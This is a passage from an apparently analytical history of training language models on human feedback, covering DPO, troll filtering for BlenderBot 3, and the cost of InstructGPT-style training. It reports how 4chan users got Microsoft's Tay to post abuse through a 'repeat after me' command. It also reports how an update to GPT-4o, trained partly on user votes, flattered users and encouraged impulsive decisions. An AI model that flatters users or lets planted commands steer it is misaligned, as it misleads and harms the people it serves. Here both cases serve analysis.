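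Rafailov and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to train a six-billion-parameter model on the Reddit comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. A different model had written the summaries in those comparisons, so the new model learned from another system's outputs, as in the translation experiments. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the new model's summaries to human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for a PPO model. Human judges preferred the new model's summaries to the PPO model's 58 per cent of the time. The new model also did better than the PPO model on news articles, which neither had trained on.

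Both methods had the same human judgements, and using them to score new samples brought no advantage over using them directly. However, PPO is hard to set up well, and the researchers may not have had a strong version. For a second task, helpful dialogue, they used a public PPO model and could not find any setting in which it did better than a pretrained model with no feedback training.

### Online and offline training compared

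*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), a Google DeepMind study, directly compared online methods, which learn from the current policy's own samples, with offline methods, which learn from a fixed dataset. It found a clear advantage for online methods. The gap was not fully explained by either the fixed dataset's poor coverage of the kinds of output that matter or the low quality of its outputs.

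They also found that policies trained offline were better than those trained online at telling which of two given outputs people would prefer, but worse at writing good outputs themselves. This makes sense because an offline method learns to rank pairs that another model wrote. It can become very good at that even if its own most probable answer appears in none of those pairs, whereas online training works on that answer directly.

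If logs were the problem, offline methods should do worse than online ones even when the model is strong. They did in this study, which supports the view. But a method can do worse than online training and still improve a model. Large models trained offline on good comparisons have improved substantially, while the chatbots of 2020 got worse.

### Bad logs and missing logs

Other causes seem sufficient to explain the early failures. In translation, learning from deterministic logs worked when the rewards were accurate but failed when they came from indifferent shoppers. In dialogue, the reward was a guess at what people enjoy, and the baseline chatbot scored only 16 out of 35. Before 2022, the only experiment that gave a strong model good human judgements of logged outputs and still failed was the summariser that learned to copy, and the version trained online copied too.

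The comparisons used in direct preference optimisation are also an unusual kind of log, because they contain two outputs for each prompt, sampled so that they differ, and judgements from people trained to compare them. A company that keeps only the outputs it showed its customers has neither the pairs nor the trained judgements. The success of offline learning after 2022 therefore shows that a fixed dataset can be enough, but not that records from eBay or a chatbot website would have been enough.

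Logs had a more basic limitation for building a general assistant, because they contain attempts only at tasks a product already does, and correcting for propensities cannot add attempts at other tasks. OpenAI got round this by using a log of requests that customers had typed into an early interface to its models, and paying labellers to write and rank the answers.

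## The view that users could not be trusted as teachers

Many researchers in translation and dialogue would have approved of leaving the judgements to labellers, because they worried about what a system might learn from the public. *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022) describes how, at worst, people could teach a model faulty reasoning, misinformation or toxic language. On this view, companies had plenty of potential teachers but were afraid to use them.

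Users can be bad teachers for three reasons. Malicious users give false feedback. Careless users click without thinking or, as eBay's customers may have done, judge something other than the output. And some users sincerely approve of a bad answer because it flatters them or because they can't see what is wrong with it. Developers can try to exclude malicious users and can average out much of the carelessness, but neither measure helps when most users sincerely approve of a bad answer.

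### Microsoft's Tay

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter and two messaging services on 23 March 2016. Tay imitated a 19-year-old American and was aimed at users aged 18 to 24. It soon began posting racist and sexist messages. Ingram (2016) reported in Fortune that it had denied the Holocaust and insulted a well-known game developer. Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours.

Microsoft itself encouraged the idea that users had taught Tay to do this. On launch day, one of its developers said that Tay got smarter the more people talked to it. The next day, Microsoft said in a statement, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." The magazine Reason (2016) and the Future of Life Institute's *Tay the racist chatbot* (2016) both said that Tay had at first repeated abuse and then begun to use it unprompted.

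The public evidence for that second step is thin. A post on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructs the attack from tweets and threads on the message board 4chan. Users there started goading Tay at about 11:00 and, for nearly six hours, got laughs but did no lasting damage. At about 16:50 somebody discovered that Tay would repeat any text that followed the words "repeat after me", and five minutes later instructions appeared on 4chan. Many of the screenshots in the press seem to have come from the trolls, so they don't show whether a "repeat after me" command came before Tay's words.

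The blogger initially assumed that Tay stored the repeated text and reused it, but withdrew the claim after finding no example. At least one offensive tweet did appear without the command, linking the comedian Ricky Gervais with Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism. The blogger considered it an ordinary mistake by a program that recombines phrases from a large body of text. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, Tay drew its associations from both its original training material and later input, without understanding the events it mentioned. An outsider can't tell which source led to a particular tweet, and the blogger had no access to Tay's code.

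It is not publicly known whether Tay learnt abuse from its users. Most of the worst posts may have come from a copying command, which involves no learning. But a chatbot that imitates its users can certainly pick up abuse. The same post quotes a developer whose chatbot turned racist a day or two after activation. The developer used the logs to trace the change to one especially hateful person.

Tay drew on users' own words. Most of the systems in this history learnt from judgements of their own outputs, though Hancock and colleagues' 2019 chatbot, which trained on replies that people suggested, was an exception. Learning from judgements is safer because a malicious user can reward a bad translation but can't easily use a policy gradient to teach the system a slur that it practically never generates. Tay was therefore a poor guide to what star ratings or thumbs-up votes would do.

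Researchers still cited Tay as a general warning. When Kreutzer and colleagues advised against updating live systems in 2020, they used Tay to illustrate the risk. Jaques and colleagues had the same worry that year, but their filter for profanity and unusable messages removed less than 2 per cent of the exchanges, so their users had apparently not been very abusive. Training in batches gives developers time to inspect the feedback and the retrained system, but it doesn't make the feedback more truthful.

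### Telling helpful users from trolls

In August 2022 Meta put a chatbot on a public website for adults in the United States. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the aim of improving the chatbot by training it on its conversations with the public, in successive large batches. Users could give any message a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down and choose a reason for disliking it. The researchers prepared for trolls, citing Tay as an example of what hostile users can do.

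Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied those preparations in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They simulated a group of users, half helpful and half hostile. Each simulated user contributed about ten messages, labelled safe or unsafe, and a classifier had to learn the difference from only 200 of them. They then tested whether the classifier could label clean messages correctly.

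The basic defence is cross-validation. The researchers split the messages into groups, trained a classifier on all groups but one, and had it predict the labels in the group they had left out. If a prediction contradicts the user's label, the label is suspect. They could remove suspect labels one by one, or remove everything from a user with too many of them. A third method combined the two, and a fourth gave each message a trust score:

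$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha f(x) + (1-\alpha)\,\bar f$$

Here $f(x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the label the user chose, $\bar f$ is the average of that probability over the same user's other messages, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the classifier gives a user's label a probability of 0.4. The score is 0.65 for a user whose other labels average 0.9, and 0.3 for a user whose other labels average 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the developers would keep the first user's label and discard the second's.

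The table shows error rates on the clean test, where guessing would give 50 per cent. "Flipping" trolls gave the wrong label 80 per cent of the time. "Lazy" trolls chose a label at random 80 per cent of the time, which is a fair model of carelessness. "Gaslight" trolls submitted only subtly abusive messages and labelled them all safe.

| Method | Helpful users only | Half flipping | Half lazy | Half gaslight |
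|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% | 16% | 21% |
| Remove suspect labels | 5% | 19% | 8% | 31% |
| Remove suspect users | 6% | 23% | 13% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 8% | 28% |
| Trust score | 4% | 15% | 9% | 30% |
| Remove all troll data, with perfect knowledge | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Without a filter, deliberately flipped labels did about twice as much damage as random ones, because a random label is right half the time. Removing suspect users, and then the suspect labels of the remaining users, worked best against flippers and came fairly close to what perfect knowledge would allow. It was also wasteful, since only 54 per cent of the examples it removed came from the users it targeted.

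All four filters made matters worse against gaslight trolls. Ju and colleagues suggest that the filters failed because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of subtle abuse. The classifier that checked the labels had learnt from the same users and made the same error. They use "troll" to mean a deliberate liar, but filtering would fail in the same way if those users sincerely believed the messages were harmless.

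A simulated public in which half the users lie is a harsh test, and 200 messages is very little data. Considering a user's other messages also helped to identify the bad ones among 527 real messages to BlenderBot 3. Ju and colleagues expect the mix of trolls to vary from place to place, and mention how differently Tay and Xiaoice, Microsoft's Chinese chatbot, fared.

### What the public taught BlenderBot 3

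The results of the public experiment came a year later in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), which analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. The paper classed a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5 per cent of its messages. By this admittedly arbitrary measure, 26 per cent were adversarial. Crowdworkers judged about 10 per cent of all user messages inappropriate, compared with 1 per cent of the chatbot's.

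The public was therefore quite hostile, but people who behave badly in a conversation may still give honest feedback on it. To check, the researchers had three crowdworkers judge messages that users had already voted on. The figures are the share of the chatbot's messages that most of the crowdworkers considered good.

| User's reaction | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
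| No reaction | 84.8% | 76.6% |
| Liked | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Disliked as off topic | 38.8% | 35.6% |
| Disliked as nonsensical | 54.4% | 48.2% |
| Disliked as inappropriate | 44.0% | 50.0% |

Dislikes from adversarial conversations were almost as informative as dislikes from other conversations. Someone trying to make a chatbot swear may still report truthfully that it has lost track of the conversation. Likes were less useful than dislikes, especially in adversarial conversations, where a liked message was only four percentage points more likely to be good than one with no reaction.

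The disagreements in standard conversations are harder to blame on trolls. Crowdworkers saw nothing wrong with more than half of the messages that ordinary users had called nonsensical. Some of those users may have been careless, but others may have known better than the crowdworkers what they had been asking for, so a disagreement doesn't prove the user was wrong.

Xu and colleagues then trained reward models on the two kinds of judgement and tested them on messages about which three crowdworkers agreed. A model trained on 94,428 reactions from users was right 80.7 per cent of the time. Removing suspicious users' reactions raised this to 82.0 per cent. A model trained on only 22,928 judgements from crowdworkers reached 88.8 per cent, and adding the filtered user reactions raised that to 89.2 per cent.

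If malice had been the main problem, filtering should have closed more of the eight-point gap. But the filter may have missed some trolls, and the test favoured the paid judgements because crowdworkers had also supplied the correct answers. The crowdworkers had judged both users' and the chatbot's messages, while the public had reacted only to the chatbot's.

Finally, the researchers trained a three-billion-parameter version of the chatbot to imitate good messages in the usual way. For bad messages they used Cringe loss, which compares each token of the message with a likely alternative and pushes the model towards the alternative. They measured how many of the new replies a reward model rated as good, and how much the replies overlapped with answers that members of the laboratory had written.

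| Data added to training | Approved by reward model | Overlap with written answers |
|---|---|---|
| No public conversations | 82.9% | 16.3 |
| Users' own messages, imitated | 79.0% | 15.3 |
| Chatbot's messages, with users' votes | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| Chatbot's messages, scored by a reward model trained on users' votes | 89.5% | 16.8 |
| Chatbot's messages, scored by a reward model trained on votes, paid judgements and safety data | 90.4% | 17.5 |

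The overlap scores are the better evidence, because the reward model that judged the replies in the first column was also used to train the chatbot in the last row. Training the chatbot to imitate the public made it worse by both measures, which is the danger people associate with Tay. Training it directly on the public's votes had mixed results. But using a reward model trained on those same votes made it better by both measures, probably because the reward model smoothed out random errors and could score the messages nobody had voted on. Votes had been too sparse for Jaques and colleagues in 2020. They were sparse here too, covering under 5 per cent of the chatbot's messages, but Meta had far more conversations.

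Training on this feedback lowered the share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations from 64 to 60 per cent. The researchers then added examples in which the chatbot declines to continue an abusive conversation, along with counterexamples in which declining would be wrong. The share of safe replies rose above 99 per cent, and the quality of the others hardly changed. Without the counterexamples, and with only one stock phrase for declining, the chatbot used the phrase so often that the reward model rated only 40 per cent of its replies as good.

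In the final evaluation, people judged 94.4 per cent of the improved chatbot's responses good, against 85.3 per cent for the original. Paid judgements contributed to that result, so the improvement was not due to the public alone. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that a company could use feedback from an unruly public to improve a chatbot without teaching it to be abusive, at least with the models and filters of 2022.

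### What labellers added and what they could not replace

The assistant recipe avoided most of these difficulties. A developer knows which labeller made each judgement, can compare it with other people's, and can stop giving work to anyone who sabotages the task, though labellers have no particular reason to. They can still be careless, but the developer can train them and check their work.

Paid crowdworkers will also give more detailed feedback than most users would. In a 2022 comparison of feedback types, Xu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to carry out tasks, such as choosing gravel for a driveway, with chatbots that could search the internet. After each reply, the crowdworkers said whether it was satisfactory. If it was not, they described the problem, identified the step that had failed, and then supplied a better search query, marked the useful part of the search results, or wrote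 a better reply. The table shows the share of responses that crowdworkers judged good for two chatbots with about three billion parameters each.

| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Written comments | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Satisfactory or not | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Better replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to the step that failed | 42.0% | 56.7% |
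| Corrections, plus satisfactory or not | 47.0% | 59.1% |

The researchers used a model called Director to learn from the yes-or-no judgements. It scores every possible next token on how likely and how acceptable it is, then combines the two scores. These simple judgements improved the stronger chatbot more than rewritten replies did, so a model can learn from a thumbs-up when the person giving it is paying attention. But the best results needed detailed corrections, and the researchers expected that asking ordinary users for so much would drive them away.

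OpenAI relied on labellers and so gave up some information that only users have. A person who asks for help with a failing program soon finds out whether the advice worked, whereas a labeller can usually judge only whether it looks right. Paid work is also expensive, and Shuster and colleagues argue that the conversations crowdworkers produce may not reflect what the public wants to talk about. The 2023 experiment gives some support to their argument, since adding more public datasets, mostly of crowdsourced or artificial dialogue, did not improve results on BlenderBot's real conversations.

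Using customers' prompts kept part of what users could contribute, and Meta found that even hostile users could supply useful conversations if someone else labelled them. After crowdworkers labelled the public's conversations, a safety classifier trained on them scored 98 out of 100 on that kind of material, up from 51 for the old classifier. The old score was low partly because the old classifier had been screening the live chatbot, so the failures left in the log were the ones it had missed. But nobody would have known about those failures without the users who provoked them.

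### The flattering version of GPT-4o

By 2025 OpenAI was also training on its users' judgements. In late April it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it within days. The updated model praised people excessively, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

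A simple sum shows how that can happen. Suppose the developers add the two rewards, with a weight $w$ on users' votes:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{main}}(x,y) + w\, r_{\text{votes}}(x,y)$$

If the main reward is 1.0 for a frank answer and 0.6 for a flattering one, and the reward from votes is 0.4 for the frank answer and 0.9 for the flattering one, the frank answer has the higher total as long as the weight on the vote reward, $w$, is below 0.8. Above 0.8, training favours the flattering answer, even though the main reward is still 0.4 higher for the frank one.

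The episode can be explained by people liking the answers, without any malice or carelessness, and OpenAI mentions neither. In a trial before the release, a small number of users preferred the new version to the old one, and it also did well on the company's automatic tests. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had reacted positively.

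Meta's troll filters would probably not have helped with flattery. They treat a vote as suspect when it contradicts the prediction of a model trained on everyone's votes. If most people reward flattery, the filters would flag the votes of the few who object to it.

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback, and it promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the fuller account, it added tests for flattery to its release process and said it would hold back a model over behaviour problems even when trials with users went well. It kept using votes, which it called "often useful", since a thumbs-down usually means that something has gone wrong.

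How much the votes contributed is uncertain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it reported no version of the update trained without the votes. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, which the company thought had made the flattery worse in some cases.

### Which of the three problems held the early work back?

Little evidence suggests that malice ruined any of the early experiments. Even at eBay, indifference and confusion about what to rate explain the useless star ratings at least as well as malice does. Fear of malicious users mainly led researchers to avoid updating live systems. That can't have kept them from finding the assistant recipe, because InstructGPT did not learn live from the public either.

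Researchers also had more reliable teachers available, such as Heidelberg's bilingual students and the crowdworkers Facebook hired. Distrust of the public is a good explanation for why companies didn't use their logs, but it doesn't explain why experiments with recruited people stayed so small.

Paying people did not stop them from sincerely approving of the wrong outputs. OpenAI's labellers had done so in 2019, when their judgments trained a summariser to copy from its source text. OpenAI could teach its labellers to judge differently, but not the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT every week by 2025.

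## The view that universities lacked data and compute

Lack of money is the obvious explanation for why early experiments with recruited people stayed small. Heidelberg's translation group asked 30 students to judge its translations. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, had them work on the task full time, and started from a model that no university could have built. On this view, academics had worked out much of the method by 2018 but couldn't afford a version large enough to show what it could do.

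"Data and compute" covers four resources: human judgements, computing for feedback training, computing for pretraining, and access to a strong pretrained model. A project can have some of these without the others. For example, a group without the computing for pretraining can still start from a model that someone else has released.

### What each project had

The table compares the main feedback projects. For one of them, *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data* (2020), Microsoft trained a ranking model on Reddit users' reactions.

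| Project | Human feedback | Starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Kreutzer and colleagues, eBay, 2018 | 148,000 star ratings; 164,065 search-and-click records | Recurrent network, 2.7 million sentence pairs |
| Kreutzer and colleagues, Heidelberg, 2018 | 800 translations rated by 16 students; 400 pairs compared by 14 | Recurrent network, 5.9 million sentence pairs |
| Hancock and colleagues, Facebook, 2019 | 60,000 suggested replies; 60,000 other user messages | Small transformer, up to 131,438 conversation examples |
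| Jaques and colleagues, MIT, 2019 | 14,232 exchanges | Recurrent networks, film dialogue and Reddit |
| Ziegler and colleagues, OpenAI, 2019 | Up to 60,000 best-of-four choices per task | GPT-2, 774 million parameters |
| *Dialogue Response Ranking Training*, Microsoft, 2020 | 133 million pairs from Reddit | GPT-2 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, OpenAI, 2020 | 64,832 comparisons | GPT-3 style, up to 6.7 billion parameters |
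| Ouyang and colleagues, OpenAI, 2022 | 12,725 demonstrations; rankings for 33,207 prompts | GPT-3, up to 175 billion parameters |

Before 2022, OpenAI had no great advantage in the amount of human feedback it collected. eBay's customers gave more than twice as many ratings as the number of comparisons OpenAI's labellers made in 2020. OpenAI had a much clearer advantage in the models it started with.

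InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt, so its 33,207 training prompts produced between 199,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. These carry less information than the same number of separate judgements, because a labeller who puts A above B and B above C has already implied that A ranks above C. Ranking nine outputs yields 36 comparisons but selects one of only $9!$ possible orders, which is about 18.5 bits of information, while 36 independent yes-or-no choices could carry 36 bits. Because of this overlap, the reward model overfitted in a single pass when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the comparisons together, so they kept all the comparisons from one prompt in the same training batch.

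The dataset was also less substantial than the demonstration count suggests. Labellers wrote the prompts for 11,295 of the 12,725 demonstrations, and the team turned some of their instructions into several training examples each by varying the worked examples that came with them. To save money, even OpenAI, whose project was the best funded in the table, usually had only one person judge each set of outputs.

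### The computing bill

Ouyang and colleagues report their compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ operations per second for a day, or about $8.6 \times 10^{19}$ operations.

| Training the 175-billion-parameter model | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Imitating demonstrations | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 1.6% |

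A cluster of 100 graphics processors, each sustaining $10^{14}$ operations a second, would need six days for the reinforcement learning and a year for the pretraining. The table leaves out the reward model, which had only 6 billion parameters regardless of the policy's size. But the paper puts the cost of all the data and training runs, including experimental ones, at a fraction of what GPT-3 cost.

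Even a fraction of GPT-3's cost could be a lot for a university. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train their 6.7-billion-parameter summariser with reinforcement learning, which is 40 days on a machine with eight GPUs. A well-equipped group might have managed one such run, but finding the right settings takes many. By comparison, each chatbot that MIT's researchers trained in 2020 took about half an hour on one GPU. Feedback training at OpenAI's scale was expensive for academics, and they could not afford pretraining at that scale.

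### What more judgements would have bought

The best evidence that a shortage of judgements limited researchers comes from an experiment by Kreutzer and colleagues at Heidelberg. When they removed human inconsistency by replacing the students' ratings with automatic scores for the same 800 translations, the system gained only 0.1 BLEU points. Removing the limit on the number of scored translations added another 4.3 points. The unlimited run also scored each translation directly against the reference, which avoided a reward model's errors, so quantity doesn't account for the whole gain. The researchers saw their result as a sign of what larger projects might achieve.

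Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI measured how much extra comparisons help when the reward model starts from a large language model. They trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, going from 8,000 comparisons to 64,000 adds about three points, and going from the smallest model to the largest adds about eleven.

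By this measure, a group with a strong model and 8,000 comparisons would not have been far behind, and it could probably have afforded to collect them. Stiennon and colleagues say that their training set took thousands of labeller hours. If it took 5,000, each comparison took between four and five minutes, and 8,000 of them would take a little over 600 hours. At a hypothetical $15 an hour, that is about $9,000. Training and supervising the labellers would add to the cost, and Stiennon and colleagues mention that this took a lot of the researchers' time.

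Academics rarely tried to buy judgements on that scale, partly because they thought paying for them was the wrong approach. Jaques and colleagues wrote in July 2019 that having people indicate their preferences by pressing a button "does not scale", and gave Christiano and colleagues' work as the example. Two months later, OpenAI published models trained on 60,000 such choices. Researchers at Heidelberg hoped that user feedback would be plentiful enough to make up for its weakness. Both groups wanted to avoid the expense of labelling, so scarcity did shape their work, even where a grant might have covered the cost.

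### Facebook's self-feeding chatbot

Facebook's January 2019 project is a good test of this view, because its researchers did not lack money and collected about as much feedback as OpenAI did that year. Braden Hancock, a doctoral student at Stanford, did most of the work at Facebook.

Hancock and colleagues' "self-feeding chatbot" asked dissatisfied users what it should have said. It also stored messages from users who seemed satisfied, as examples of what a person might say at that point. The researchers then retrained it on both kinds of example. The users were crowdworkers whom Facebook paid to chat naturally, and nobody cleaned up what they wrote. Nearly half of the suggestions were unusable as replies, since many people described a good answer ("tell me what your favorite breakfast food is") instead of giving one.

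The model was tiny, with one or two layers and two attention heads per layer. Attention heads are the components that let a transformer relate one word to another. The chatbot selected stored replies rather than writing its own. One network turned the conversation into a list of numbers, another did the same for each possible reply, and the chatbot picked the reply whose numbers matched best. In live chats it chose from 127,712 replies, all taken from conversations between crowdworkers who were getting to know each other.

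The researchers measured progress by showing the chatbot a conversation and asking it to pick, from 20 possible replies, the one a person had actually written. Random guessing would be right 5 per cent of the time.

| Training data | With 20,000 human conversation examples | With all 131,438 |
|---|---|---|
| Human conversations only | 30.3% | 44.7% |
| Plus 60,000 messages from satisfied users | 35.4% | 45.0% |
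| Plus 60,000 suggested replies | 37.8% | 45.8% |
| Plus both | 39.7% | 46.3% |
| Plus 32,000 of the chatbot's own replies that seemed to satisfy users | 22.7% | 40.4% |

Feedback helped most when the chatbot had little else to learn from. With 20,000 human examples, the two kinds of feedback together raised its accuracy by 9.4 points, to slightly above the 39.1 per cent it reached with 60,000 human examples and no feedback. The 120,000 examples from its own conversations therefore improved accuracy about as much as 40,000 more human examples did. With the full set of human conversations, the same feedback added only 1.6 points. Feedback was slightly more useful when some of it came from an updated version of the chatbot. When the researchers retrained the chatbot halfway through collecting 40,000 suggestions, its accuracy was 0.4 points higher than when they collected them all from the original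 version.

Despite these gains, the chatbot remained poor. When it had to choose among 10,000 replies instead of 20, the best version chose correctly 2.8 per cent of the time. In one published conversation, someone asked an earlier version what its favourite drink was, and it answered that it loved animals and worked at a zoo.

More feedback would probably not have fixed this. The satisfaction predictor was already good with 1,000 rated examples, scoring 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 40 times as many raised the score only to 0.90. Recognising an excellent reply was much harder. After training on more than 34,000 ratings, the model was right at most 70 per cent of the time when it called a reply excellent, even if it had to find only a tenth of the excellent ones. Hancock and colleagues point out that recognising a good reply is much the same problem as choosing one. A reward model has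 to make this kind of distinction, and a network with one or two layers had apparently learned too little about conversation to do so. Hancock and colleagues did not try a larger network on the same ratings, so this explanation is an inference.

Facebook could have paid for a larger model. The paper cites BERT and OpenAI's first GPT, two pretrained transformers that anyone could download by the end of 2018, but its chatbot started from ready-made representations of single words and learnt the rest from the conversations. Nothing like GPT-3 existed in January 2019, and the first GPT-2 model came out a month later. Facebook could not have built a general assistant then either, for reasons that had little to do with its budget.

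### Companies with money and users

The other companies in this history also fit the scarcity view poorly. eBay had more ratings than it could use. Amazon could supply nearly 1.3 million product descriptions for the 2017 translation contest. Google had led machine translation for years, and Ziegler and colleagues list its 2016 system among those trained by reinforcement learning on automatic scores.

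Microsoft's ranking project is the hardest case to explain on this view. It started from GPT-2, as Ziegler and colleagues had done, and trained on about 2,000 times as many pairs as Stiennon and colleagues used for their reward model. Its ranker predicted which reply people would respond to better, while the usual measure, the probability a language model assigns to a reply, had almost no predictive power. The researchers combined the ranker with a second model that judged whether a reply seemed human. They used both to choose among a chatbot's candidate replies and found that people preferred the results. They had most of a reward model and a pretrained generator. *Dialogue Response Ranking Training* suggests reinforcement learning on the ranker's scores as future work. OpenAI published its summariser, which took that step, in the same month.

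Reddit reactions measure popularity rather than helpfulness, so a model trained to maximise them might have become merely provocative. But the project had the pretrained model, the data and the backing of a rich company, and its researchers had already thought of the missing step.

Scarcity explains the years from 2020 to 2022 much better. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 but did not release its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so outsiders could not apply their own reinforcement learning to it. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) used this paid access to have OpenAI's models improve a text in line with a person's written comments, then fine-tuned a model on the best of the improved versions. In a simple test, the models had to remove offensive words from a sentence as instructed. The largest GPT-3 succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time, one with about 6.7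 billion parameters 8.7 per cent, and the two smallest about 1 per cent. A group that could use only small models of that generation might reasonably have concluded that written feedback didn't work.

### How long a gap in scale lasts

University researchers in machine translation had faced a similar shortage of data and compute before. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2005 talk in which Google's Franz Och showed translation quality rising steadily as the company trained its language model on more text. The largest training run used more than a trillion words and over a thousand processor cores. Academics in the audience feared for their grants and dissertations. Large commercial systems then led the rankings for translation into English for years, until an academic group won convincingly in 2013 on modest hardware. By then computers were faster,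 and free software called KenLM had reduced the computing power needed to train large language models of the older kind.

Saphra and colleagues conclude that gaps in scale are temporary, and that smaller groups can help close them by writing more efficient software. But eight years is longer than the six that passed between Heidelberg's first human-feedback experiment and InstructGPT. They also warn that computing power may no longer grow fast enough to close the gap as it did before. In 2023 the gap narrowed for a different reason, when a company released a model it had already paid to train.

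### After LLaMA

Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers in late February 2023, and within about a week somebody had leaked them to the public. On 13 March a group at Stanford released Alpaca, an assistant based on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The group had one of OpenAI's models write 52,000 instructions and answers for less than $500. They then trained LLaMA to imitate them, which took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100. This training used 24 processor-hours, compared with the roughly 82,000 Meta had used to pretrain the model.

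Alpaca reproduced only the first step of the assistant recipe. Its demonstrations came from a model that OpenAI had already trained on human feedback, so Stanford's students could buy answers shaped by labellers' preferences without the expense of hiring labellers themselves. In May, another Stanford project, AlpacaFarm, covered the later steps. It used commercial models to compare outputs, at about a fiftieth of the cost of crowdworkers, and supplied working versions of PPO and several alternative methods. Direct preference optimisation also came from Stanford that month.

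In October the company Hugging Face released Zephyr, an open model from the French company Mistral that it had fine-tuned with direct preference optimisation. The comparisons came from UltraFeedback, a dataset that *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also uses and describes. Various language models wrote four answers to each prompt, and GPT-4 scored them for honesty, helpfulness, truthfulness and how well they followed instructions. The highest-scoring answer was marked as preferred and a random one of the other three as rejected, which produced about 61,000 training pairs without any human judge.

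The first academic assistant appeared less than three weeks after researchers gained access to a strong model, and by the end of the year small groups had altered every step of the recipe. This strongly supports the view that access had been the main obstacle. But researchers also had three advantages that nobody had in 2019: ChatGPT as an example to aim for, OpenAI's published method, and OpenAI models that could supply demonstrations and judgements for a few hundred dollars.

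An earlier case tests this view more cleanly. OpenAI published its summary comparisons in September 2020, and in June 2021 the volunteer group EleutherAI released GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, nearly as many as OpenAI's largest feedback-trained summariser. From then on, any university with enough processors could have tried to repeat the 2020 experiment. Rafailov and colleagues used this model and these comparisons to test direct preference optimisation, but not until 2023. GPT-J's release did not set off a rush of research like the one that followed LLaMA. The cost of reinforcement learning may have put some groups off, and a summariser is much less exciting than an assistant. Anthropic did not release its comparisons of assistant replies, which Rafailov and colleagues also used, until April 2022.

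### Open work since 2023

Academic research on learning from feedback has become cheap enough to be routine. *From r to Q* (2024) used four graphics processors for its supervised training on summarisation, with Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) applied PPO to the same model and to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the resulting summaries beat those of the supervised models 70 and 68 per cent of the time, respectively. Adding the paper's own method for identifying the training examples behind unsatisfactory answers raised these figures to 79 and 73 per cent.

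All three of these later studies used OpenAI's summary comparisons. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (October 2026) also analyses them, and counts 92,842 in the training portion of the public release and 84,625 in the validation portions, well above the 64,832 in the original paper. Six years on, academics who wanted a large set of careful human judgements were still using one that a company had paid for. Many also used GPT-4 to judge their final models, so commercial systems had taken over all the jobs that InstructGPT's labellers once did.

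The most ambitious open project of this period was Tülu 3. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI released its models, data and code in November 2024. Tülu 3 started from Meta's Llama 3.1, and its average score across a set of standard benchmarks was higher than those of Meta's own assistant versions and GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. In January 2025 the institute extended the method to the largest Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, and reported results close to those of the full GPT-4o. This showed that an open group with a strong enough starting model could match the feedback training of companies that kept their methods secret, at least on public benchmarks. However, the project still relied on pretraining that Meta had paid for, and it used GPT-4o to judge many of its comparisons.

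Access to a strong model was close to necessary for building a general assistant, and the lack of it is a good reason why no university produced one between 2020 and early 2023. Access alone was not enough, or the open release of GPT-J would have had more effect. Before 2020, a lack of data and compute explains little beyond the small size of some academic experiments. Facebook and Microsoft could have afforded larger experiments, but they used feedback to pick better replies for chatbots that were expected only to chat.

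## The view that the field aimed at metrics and single tasks

On this view, the earlier research did not lead to the assistant recipe mainly because its aims were limited, as they were in Facebook's and Microsoft's chatbot projects. This involves two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that researchers relied on automatic scores, which would explain why human feedback seemed to add so little. The second is that they worked on one task at a time, which would explain why nobody ended up with a model that could do many.

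### BLEU as reward, rater and final score

For each length from one to four words, BLEU measures the share of an output's word sequences that also occur in the reference translation. If those shares are $p_1$ to $p_4$, the output has $c$ words and the reference has $r$, the score is

$$\text{BLEU} = \min\!\left(1,\; e^{\,1-r/c}\right)\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

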